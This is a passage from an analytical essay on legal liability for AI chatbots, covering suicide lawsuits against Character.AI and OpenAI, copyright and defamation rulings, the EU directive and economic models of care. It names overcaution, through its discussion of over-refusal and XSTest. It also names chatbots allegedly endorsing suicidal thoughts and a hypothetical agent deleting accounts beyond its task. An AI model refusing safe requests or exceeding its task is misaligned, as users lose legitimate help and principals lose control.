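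The older media cases are also only partly comparable. A studio sells the same video game to everyone and cannot know that one player is in danger. A chatbot provider's system receives each message before it replies and could respond differently to a user who mentions suicide. This is a good reason to expect a provider to act on warning signs, but not to hold it liable for every dark storyline.

Defendants cannot automatically appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. Two digital rights groups, CDT and EFF, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), but the case settled before an appeals court ruled.

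### When an app is a product

Garcia's strict liability claim required a defective product. Florida law does not define "product", and American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. For example, they have refused to apply strict liability to *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Conway compared Garcia's claim with a suit against the ride service Lyft, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver said that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas in it.

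Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Commentators sometimes leave out this limit and report that she treated the language model as a product. The Hangzhou court later classified a general chatbot as a service and made liability depend on fault.

The distinction between design and content is easy to apply to some of Garcia's allegations, such as the lack of an age check, which an engineer could add without knowing anything the characters say. It is hard to apply to the human mannerisms, because "Uhm" is both a design choice and a word in the output. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Every output depends on the design of the system, so this reasoning could turn almost any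 complaint about content into one about design.

Goldman goes too far in concluding that, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, the distinction is illusory. A court could ask whether the proposed fix would work the same way whatever the chatbot said. A limit on daily use would pass this test, but a ban on sad stories would not. Crisis responses are harder to classify because the software has to analyze the conversation before it can respond.

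### How a duty of care arose

Garcia also claimed negligence, which required her to show that the company owed her son, Sewell, a duty of care. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken the person into its custody and control, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the company had no physical control over Sewell. She argued that its control over the app was enough, but cited no legal authority for this.

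Conway found a duty on another ground. Under Florida law, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must reduce it or take sufficient precautions. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the risks and released the app anyway. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), two practising lawyers, note that this alleged awareness was based partly on the product's premature release.

A duty established this way is broad, since almost every consumer product creates some foreseeable risk. But besides a duty, Garcia would have had to prove that the company's precautions were inadequate and that better ones would have prevented her son's death.

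The failure-to-warn claim also survived. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Goldman asks whether she would have seen a warning, since her son was the user. A notice on the chat screen would probably not have reached her, but a higher age rating in the app store might have.

Conway dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and it had not targeted Garcia herself.

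### How Google stayed in the case

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. According to the complaint, Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed a chatbot model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google. Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left that November to start their own company. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

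Conway accepted two theories at this stage, one of which was that Google had made a component of the product. She said that using technology similar to LaMDA would not be enough, because Google had published that technology. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app's design and had played a substantial part in building Google's own models into the app.

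Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge and substantial help. She relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models to show knowledge. She said Google's computing services were substantial help because the app could not have existed without them. In 2023, the Supreme Court had cleared Twitter of aiding terrorists who used the same service as everyone else. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

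A component maker is liable only if the component was itself defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration caused the defect. The ruling therefore does not make every developer that lets others build on its model strictly liable for their apps, as Goldman worries it could. A developer that sells standard access to thousands of customers would have a much better defence than Google.

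His criticism of the aiding claim is stronger. Google's concerns dated from 2021, and either company might have addressed them before Sewell first used the app. Conway could not consider evidence of that when ruling on the motion to dismiss.

### The settlement

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to CNN's Duffy. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". The documents did not disclose its terms (*Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

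JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it. Neither side appears to have reopened it, so no court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death or whether its outputs were protected speech.

### Whether a safer design was feasible

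An influential summary of American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, defines a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Roughly, the company should have made the change if

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of harm, *L* is the size of the harm, and *C* is the cost of the change, including any loss of usefulness to other users.

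States differ on how a claimant can prove that a design is defective. Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2015 that a claimant can rely on what ordinary consumers expect and need not prove that an alternative design existed, though an alternative is still useful evidence. In California, a claimant can also show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Shifting the burden this way helps claimants against chatbot companies, because the companies hold nearly all the data on how their products behave.

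An age check alone would not have helped Sewell, because a 14-year-old was old enough for an app rated 12 and over. The alternative design would have had to combine the check with a safer version for minors, or exclude them. Its drawbacks include asking adults for identification, or relying on software that sometimes mistakes them for children. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online. A month after Conway's ruling, however, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. That decision makes age checks easier to defend for chatbots that engage in sexual role play than for those that help with homework.

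**Crisis responses** depend on detecting a crisis, and even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. According to JURIST, OpenAI has said that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. A detector that caught 99% of those users and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake, so only about one alert in eight would be right.

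The right response therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a helpline number to 8 million people who do not need it does little harm, so leaving it out is hard to justify. Alerting the police about them would be unreasonable. Ending a conversation is somewhere in between, since it might cut off a person in real danger from something that was helping. A provider could make mistakes rarer by using stronger measures only after repeated warning signs.

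Session limits are easy to implement and don't require anyone to judge what a conversation means. But their benefit is harder to prove, because a user who reaches the limit can open another app, and a short conversation can also do harm. Garcia's best evidence for a limit would have been the journal entry in which her son wrote that he could not go a day without the character.

### Raine v. OpenAI

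Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, before he died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If proven, this would be good evidence of a feasible alternative, because OpenAI would already have built and deployed the necessary tool. OpenAI could answer that a song lyric is easier to recognise than a crisis, and that refusing a request for lyrics does the user little harm.

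In November 2025 OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before first using it.

The history is relevant to causation, though the parents can answer that people already at risk are the ones a safeguard should protect. The 100 messages help both sides because they show that OpenAI had a safeguard that often worked as intended, but also suggest that the system detected the danger 100 times and let the conversations continue. Anthropic faced a similar problem when a judge treated its lyric filters as a sign that the company knew about infringement.

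### The suits that followed

On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco brought Raine and similar cases together to handle shared evidence and legal issues. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families were still contesting on 1 December whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No verdict or final ruling on liability appears to have been reported in any of these cases by early December.

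The rulings so far are mostly procedural. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who had killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The same month, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked and give his chat logs to lawyers for his ex-girlfriend, who claimed he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, and it required little of the company, which had already suspended the account.

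It is harder to say whether an AI company owes a duty to people whom its users harm. A widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow also argues that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Under Conway's approach, much would depend on whether the gunman's messages made the danger foreseeable.

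State governments have sued too. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas then brought its own suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products are safe, including through age ratings of 12+ and 13+. This approach avoids much of the difficulty over causation, because a state can usually challenge a misleading safety claim without proving that it caused a particular death.

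### Safety changes after the lawsuits

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their products after parents sued them.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Pop-up with a suicide prevention helpline, and a notice after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for users under 18 |
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly activity reports for parents |
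| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and alerts about signs of acute distress |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 |

The timing suggests that lawsuits influenced these decisions but does not prove it, since regulators and the press were also paying attention. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it planned to improve.

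The Raines may be able to use such changes as evidence. Federal courts do not let a jury treat a later safety measure as proof of negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix their products. A claimant can still use the measure to show that it was feasible, if the company disputes this. California's state courts, however, have admitted such evidence in strict liability cases since 1974. In China, the two Ultraman courts drew opposite conclusions from such changes.

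The helpline pop-up is better evidence of what the company should reasonably have done in 2023 than the end of open-ended chat for minors. The pop-up appeared in the same month as Garcia's suit and was evidently easy to add, while ending open-ended chat meant giving up part of the business.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled by legislation the question that Conway approached cautiously. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive classifies software as a product, including AI systems and cloud services. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

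Liability is strict. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and the needs of the people it is meant for. A companion app designed to appeal to teenagers would therefore have to be safe for teenagers. If a component is defective, such as a model inside another company's app, both the component's maker and the app's manufacturer can be liable.

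The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and some data. It does not cover copyright infringement, damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers or Liang.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant's evidence makes the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breached safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

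These rules would help a parent whose lawyers could read the chat logs but could not find out how the company had tested its model. They would help less against OpenAI's argument in Raine, because a teenager's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show a likely causal link, no matter how much the company discloses.

EU law also distinguishes between design and content. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied the older directive to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

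A chatbot provider could argue that a harmful answer is bad advice of the same kind. The comparison is weak because a chatbot's software generates its text, while a newspaper prints text that somebody wrote. Until a court decides the point, claimants would be safer relying on the lack of an age check or crisis response than on the words of an answer.

Existing chatbots will come under the new rules gradually. A model released in November 2026 falls under the old directive, which did not clearly cover software. But a substantial modification counts as placing a new product on the market, so providers that regularly replace their models will soon be covered. They also remain liable for defects caused by their updates or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety.

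In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused a harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. Europeans who are defamed by a chatbot or lose money because of a false answer must therefore rely on national law and its ordinary rules of proof.

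## What the rulings reward and punish in developers' conduct

Courts have credited AI companies for reviewing uploads, blocking copies and answering complaints, but have used some of these same measures against them. The table lists the main liability cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Harm | Who answered | Standard | Precaution that counted | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
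| Ultraman, Guangzhou | Copied character | Provider | No fault for the order, fault for damages | Missing complaint channel, warning and labels | Order, 10,000 yuan | Final |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou | Copied character | Platform | Fault | Blocking and review, but only after the suit | Deletion, 30,000 yuan | Upheld on appeal |
| Medusa, Shanghai | Copied character | User | Fault, for the platform | Review, complaint channel, quick removal | 50,000 yuan from the user | Final |
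| Getty v. Stability AI | Copied watermarks | Stability, for older versions | No fault needed | Better filtering of later training data | Voluntary undertaking | Appeal pending on a copyright point |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Copied lyrics | OpenAI | No fault for the order, negligence for damages | None taken; a licence or retraining would have counted | Order, damages to be set | Under appeal |
| GEMA v. Suno | Copied melodies | Suno | No fault for the order, fault for damages | None | Order, damages to be set | Not final |
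| Like Company v. Google | Reused news articles | Undecided | Proposed: business model or inadequate measures | Measures against unlawful reuse | None yet | Advisory opinion |
| Concord v. Anthropic | Copied lyrics | Undecided | No fault needed for direct infringement | Guardrails | None yet | Ruling awaited |
| Liang, Hangzhou | Invented campus | Nobody | Fault | Notices and retrieval | None | Final |
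| Baidu, Nanjing | Invented conviction | Baidu | Publisher's duty of review | Inadequate response to complaints | Written apology | Upheld on appeal |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Invented accusation | Nobody | Fault | Warnings | None | Summary judgment |
| Publishers v. Google, Munich | False link to scams | Google | No fault for the order | Missing check against sources | Order | Interim |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Death of a user | Undecided | Product defect and negligence | Age check and reporting tools, allegedly missing | Undisclosed settlement | Settled |

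Most injunctions did not require the provider to be at fault, but awards of damages usually did. Precautions therefore do more to reduce the damages a provider owes than to spare it from having to change its model.

### When a precaution pays for itself

Courts can judge fault by much the same comparison of risk and cost as they use for a product's design. In a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, treated an owner as at fault for leaving out a precaution if its burden (*B*) was smaller than the probability of an accident (*P*) times the size of the injury (*L*):

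$$B < P \times L$$

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains how this affects a firm's decisions. If a firm spends *x* on care, an accident has probability *p(x)* and causes harm *h*. The best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the firm pays both costs, so it chooses that level. Under fault liability the firm pays no damages if it has taken the care the court requires, so it also chooses the best level if the court sets the required care at that level.

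Fault liability can encourage a firm to deploy its product more widely than strict liability does. Suppose a song generator earns 30 yuan per thousand songs, and a good filter costs 10 yuan per thousand songs but still leaves 25 yuan of expected harm to songwriters. Under fault liability, a provider that uses the filter earns 20 yuan per thousand songs and has an incentive to expand. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the 25 yuan of harm, so it loses 5 yuan. It must then raise its price, find a better filter or withdraw the service.

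These results assume that victims sue and recover their full losses, which rarely happens. In another invented example, a filter costs 1 million yuan a year. Without it, a model copies 200 protected works a year. Each owner has a 10% chance of suing, and a court awards 10,000 yuan per work, the sum in the Guangzhou case. The provider's expected damages are

$$200 \times 0.10 \times 10{,}000 = 200{,}000 \text{ yuan}$$

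Damages alone therefore do not give the provider a financial reason to add the filter. If each copy really costs its owner 10,000 yuan, the filter prevents 2 million yuan of harm, and a court applying Hand's formula would find the provider careless for not using it. But the provider saves 800,000 yuan by leaving it out, because it pays damages for only a tenth of the harm.

Shavell proposes dividing the damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay. An award of 100,000 yuan per work would bring the expected damages to 2 million yuan. American copyright law can have a similar effect through statutory damages and class actions, in which one suit covers many copyright owners. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, although it concerned pirated copies rather than outputs.

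An injunction changes this calculation because repeating a violation can cost far more than the original one. Suppose the 20 owners who sue obtain orders with a fine of 100,000 yuan per violation, and the unfiltered model would violate them 15 times a year. The expected fines would be 1.5 million yuan a year, so the filter would now save the developer money.

The Munich orders set a maximum fine of €250,000 per violation, and German courts impose such a fine only if the company was at fault for the violation. A provider with a good filter might therefore avoid a fine even if one copy gets through.

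Competition for customers does little to protect songwriters and people like Mark Walters, because they are usually not customers. Developers' incentive to avoid harming them has to come mostly from liability.

### Whether control becomes a liability

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) contrasts phone companies, which do not know what their callers say and are not liable for it, with newspapers, which choose their words and are liable for them. An AI company that hopes to be treated like a phone company might hesitate to inspect what its model produces.

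Two rulings give developers some reason to hesitate before adding safeguards. The judge in Concord treated Anthropic's guardrails as a sign that the company knew about infringement, and the Hangzhou court treated the platform's later blocking of Ultraman as proof that it could have acted earlier.

Other courts have rewarded such measures. The judge in Bartz credited Anthropic's filter, the Shanghai court cleared a platform that had a working review system, and the Guangzhou court reduced damages because the defendant added filters after the claim. The ruling in Cox has also removed most of the risk that Concord created.

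The Munich court also relied on OpenAI's control, but OpenAI had that control because it trained and designed the model, so it could not have avoided liability by giving up its filters. On balance, the rulings give companies little reason to remove guardrails.

Liability is more likely to discourage internal testing than filtering. A filter prevents some of the harm it detects, but a test report that reveals a problem can make the company look worse unless the company fixes it. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls liability "actively perverse" in certain respects. Ramakrishnan is particularly concerned because society relies on developers to discover the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models).

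A lawyer's commentary for Bloomberg Law nevertheless advises companies to record their safety tests, because the records can be a crucial defence. That advice suits a company whose tests went well or led to changes. The Supreme People's Court's rule on training records and the EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence also make it riskier to have no records to present, but neither rule lets a court obtain the results of a test that the company never ran.

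### Warnings in place of accuracy

Adding a warning costs a company almost nothing, while improving retrieval or training can be expensive. If a warning protects the company in court just as well, the company has little legal reason to pay for accuracy.

*Walters* supports this concern most strongly, because the court relied partly on general notices that ChatGPT could be wrong. The Hangzhou court also gave weight to notices in the case of the invented campus, but it required technical measures too. The judge in Starbuck's case refused to assume at the outset that readers had seen any warning.

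The Munich court did not accept this kind of defence. In the translation Schneier quotes, it described AI Overviews as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reach a similar conclusion from American product liability law. They would require warnings where a model is especially likely to defame someone, but would not let a warning excuse careless design.

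A court could sensibly credit a warning only for losses it might have prevented. These include the losses of a user who could have checked the answer, but not those of a company that the answer calls a scam.

### Refusing too much

Liability can also make a provider too cautious. Shavell shows that firms tend to take more care than the law requires when courts might misjudge how careful they were. A firm that falls just short of the standard pays for the whole harm, while one just above it pays nothing, so a little extra care can save a firm from paying damages.

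Refusing is particularly attractive to a provider because the user bears most of the loss and is unlikely to sue over it. If an answer would earn the provider 0.01 yuan, be worth 1 yuan to the user and carry 0.05 yuan of expected liability, the provider does best by refusing, even though the answer would do far more good than harm.

Broad orders increase this risk. KWM read the Guangzhou order as covering any Ultraman-related prompt, so complying could mean blocking a film student's question about the costume. Google could comply with the Munich order by showing no overview for searches about scams, although a user trying to avoid a real scam might want the overview.

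Several rulings leave room for useful answers. The Hangzhou court refused to order the platform to block every Ultraman keyword. Advocate General Szpunar would let chatbots repeat the facts in news articles. The Hangzhou false-answer ruling does not make a provider liable for every mistake. These decisions make blanket refusals harder to justify as legally necessary.

Over-refusal also has causes besides liability. In *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues gave chatbots 250 safe questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused more than a third outright. The test predates every ruling in the table, so those rulings cannot explain the result. A test of the rulings' influence would compare refusals before and after a ruling, and in countries with and without an order.

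### Fixing only the claimant's example

In the invented example, the orders made a filter for all 200 works worthwhile. But the provider might be able to block the 20 works named in the orders for 50,000 yuan. It would then avoid the fines and save 950,000 yuan, while the model continued to copy the other 180 works.

The Getty case is the clearest evidence of this problem, because blocking the claimant's prompts ended the claim about outputs. Rules based on complaints have a similar weakness. Under China's 2026 guidance, a provider that receives a notice can stop one false accusation without finding out why its model generated it.

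The Guangzhou order is harder to satisfy with a narrow fix, because it covers pictures substantially similar to Ultraman whatever the prompt. The orders GEMA obtained go further and prohibit the companies from keeping the works in their models. They name only a few songs, but a developer that has to retrain its model anyway might as well remove duplicates throughout its training data. Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers also discourages narrow fixes, since it requires the company to apply its guardrails to new models.

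A court could test a repair by asking an independent expert to try new prompts, including some for works that the claimant does not own. This would show whether the company had fixed the model more broadly or only for the examples in evidence. The test would add expense, so it makes more sense for a large provider than for a small website.

### Indemnities, insurance and licences

Some companies have used contracts to reassure customers. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot tools, and to pay any resulting judgment. The promise applied only if the customer used the built-in filters and did not try to produce infringing material. OpenAI made a similar promise to business customers two months later.

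Such promises give the provider a reason to improve its filters, because the provider must pay when they fail. The conditions attached to them resemble the distinction courts draw between ordinary use and steering. But a promise to a customer does not compensate a songwriter who never finds the copy.

Contracts can also shift costs from AI companies to their clients. Bloomberg Law's commentary advises AI companies to require clients to report unexpected uses, and to bar them from modifying a model or using it for mental health, employment or finance without permission. It also suggests having clients indemnify the company for suits arising from their modifications or high-risk uses. Indemnity makes sense if the client caused the problem, but if the model itself was defective, it moves the cost away from the company best able to fix the model.

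Insurers are trying to limit which AI claims they cover. Fenwick explains that older policies, such as those for data breaches or software errors, could cover AI claims without mentioning AI. Insurers now define their AI coverage more explicitly, usually through exclusions.

Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, has written several of these exclusions. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes an optional form, dated January 2026, for general business policies. The form excludes generative AI claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

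It is unclear how many businesses have lost coverage. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk vice president who helped write the AI exclusion forms said interest was high but did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use three of the forms. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

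Insurance exclusions can reduce both compensation and the incentive to take precautions. An insurer that can observe a provider's precautions has reason to charge providers with good filters less, which rewards them every year instead of only after a lawsuit. Without insurance, a small provider that causes a large loss may go bankrupt. The largest AI companies can cover ordinary claims themselves, so the exclusions matter more for businesses that build on their models.

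Licensing is a third response. Bloomberg Law's commentary cites OpenAI's agreements with Axel Springer, Condé Nast, News Corp and The Associated Press, and describes licensing as increasingly safer than litigation. But OpenAI signed all four before the Munich court ruled on outputs, and a developer may also want publishers' current news and archives for other reasons, so the deals are weak evidence that the rulings changed its behaviour. They also favour large publishers, since negotiating with a single illustrator may cost more than the licence is worth.

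### Models that anyone can download

After releasing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, a developer cannot apply its filters to users' copies, recall them all or make users install an update. Most of its useful precautions come before release, when it chooses the training data and tests what the model has memorised.

Under fault liability, a hosted service can start with a modest filter and improve it after a complaint, but an open-weight developer has to consider the harm from every copy over the model's lifetime, including copies whose users have removed the refusals. Ayres and Balkin would hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, and developers can easily foresee that users will remove refusals.

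The Munich court's view that weights can contain a copy gives developers a further reason to look for memorised works before release. The test that Cooper and colleagues ran on Llama needed only the weights and the text of a book, so Meta could have run it first. The English ruling in Getty gives developers much less reason to look for memorised works.

China's guidance and the EU's product liability rules both treat some open-source developers more leniently. This makes sense for a university group that shares its research. But a broad exemption could leave a company with less liability for publishing a risky model than for hosting it and keeping the ability to intervene.

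### Proposals for fault and strict liability

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main form of tort liability for companies that develop foundation models, which are general models that others build on. Negligence is flexible enough that courts can apply it to new risks without waiting for legislation. It also has an advantage over strict liability when several companies contribute to a harm. Shavell shows that if two independent firms split the damages under strict liability, each takes too little care because it pays for only part of the harm. Under negligence, if only one firm is careless, it pays all the damages.

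Juries already judge complex designs with the help of experts, which partly answers the common objection that courts are poor judges of a technology that changes quickly. According to Zhao, a California jury found Meta negligent in March 2026 for how it designed Instagram. However, the advocacy group Fathom points out that judges and jurors without technical expertise set the standard only after someone has been injured, perhaps ten years after the company chose its tests. Hindsight could make an obscure risk look obvious.

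A developer may instead argue that nobody could have predicted the particular way its AI caused an injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* rejects that defence when it rests only on a novel or obscure chain of events. That limit is sensible because a company that releases an unpredictable system can foresee that the system will do harm in some unexpected way. But the argument is too broad if it makes every injury foreseeable, since negligence would then amount to strict liability.

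In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) prefers strict liability to negligence. He argues that negligence only requires companies to adopt established safety practices, whereas strict liability also rewards them for inventing better ones. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide how much care was reasonable. Companies would also have to consider the harm that remains after every known precaution when deciding whether to release a model.

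Critics worry that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise the benefits that companies do not capture. The reply is persuasive if courts measure the harm accurately and subsidies reach the right projects. Otherwise, strict liability could stop a useful service whose benefits mostly go to people other than its provider.

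Product liability is not always strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts have moved towards negligence for design and warning defects, since claimants often have to identify a reasonable alternative design or an inadequate warning. Some claimants would therefore still have to argue about precautions even if a chatbot were classed as a product. Liability for manufacturing defects is closer to truly strict liability, but it is hard to say what would count as a manufacturing defect when a model works exactly as its developer built it.

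*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that opt in, and that certified developers be protected from liability for customers' misuse. This would give developers an incentive to meet standards before anyone is hurt, and more certainty than a jury can. But certified developers would have less reason to exceed the standard, and victims might be able to sue only a user who has no money.

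### Treating AI as the company's agent

Ayres and Balkin compare an AI program to a "risky agent" that acts for people or companies but has no intentions. They would hold those people and companies to objective standards such as reasonable care, so a company could not lower its duty by replacing an employee with a chatbot.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a similar result from a Canadian tribunal in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but no such policy existed. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. Unlike the provider in the Hangzhou false-answer case, Air Canada was using its chatbot to explain its own terms.

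For defamation, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether a model's designers took reasonable care, even if the claimant is a public figure. They argue that the actual malice rule protects human speakers from fear of being sued, and that a program has no such fear. But the company that provides the program does fear lawsuits, and the Supreme Court created the rule in 1964 for another company, the *New York Times*. A provider afraid of lawsuits could refuse to discuss politicians, and its users would lose accurate answers as well as false ones.

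They also propose a safe harbour for copyright, under which a developer could claim fair use if it took reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as filtering prompts and outputs and removing content when its owner asks. This would reward guardrails more predictably than the American cases do. However, it would not pay authors whose books a developer used without copying them in an output, and a fixed list of steps could soon become outdated.

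In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. They would attribute that conduct to people or companies without making the AI a legal person. This could help where a law requires intent, but a company might then be held responsible for an intention that none of its staff had.

Calling an AI an agent also does not establish whose agent it is. If a user asks an AI agent to tidy a company's files and it deletes the accounts, either the user or the provider could be the principal. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes examining how the user and the system planned the task and who had control, and reserving strict or product liability for cases in which the AI worked as a simple tool. This approach suits a long task with complete records, but it could be expensive to apply, and the provider usually holds the records.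 The paper accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when such evidence is unavailable.

Juries may complicate all these proposals by blaming the AI itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

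In 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company. Even a small shift to the victim can matter, because a few American states bar victims from recovering anything if they were at all at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from either. This would help the victim when the user has no money, but it can be harsh on a company that was barely at fault. In their example of a $100,000 loss, a defendant with 1% of the fault might have to pay $99,000. The experiment is only a rough guide to real trials, since its participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury.

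### Harm that reaches everyone or destroys too much

A lawsuit works best when an identifiable person has suffered a loss large enough to justify the expense of suing. If a chatbot's bad tax advice cost 10 million people 5 yuan each, the total loss would be 50 million yuan, but hardly anyone would sue, and many would never notice the loss. Shavell considers public enforcement more suitable when victims do not know they have been harmed. The suits by American states against OpenAI are one form of public enforcement.

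Other harms have no clear victim or cause. A voter usually cannot prove that AI-generated disinformation changed an election, and a novelist may be unable to show which machine-written books replaced her sales. Weil accepts that liability handles election interference poorly. He also describes a company whose open release helps competitors advance, which pressures another developer to be less careful. Someone harmed by the second developer could sue it, but could not realistically sue the first. In *The limits of liability*, he adds that liability alone cannot solve public-good problems, where everyone benefits from something that no company has enough reason to fund.

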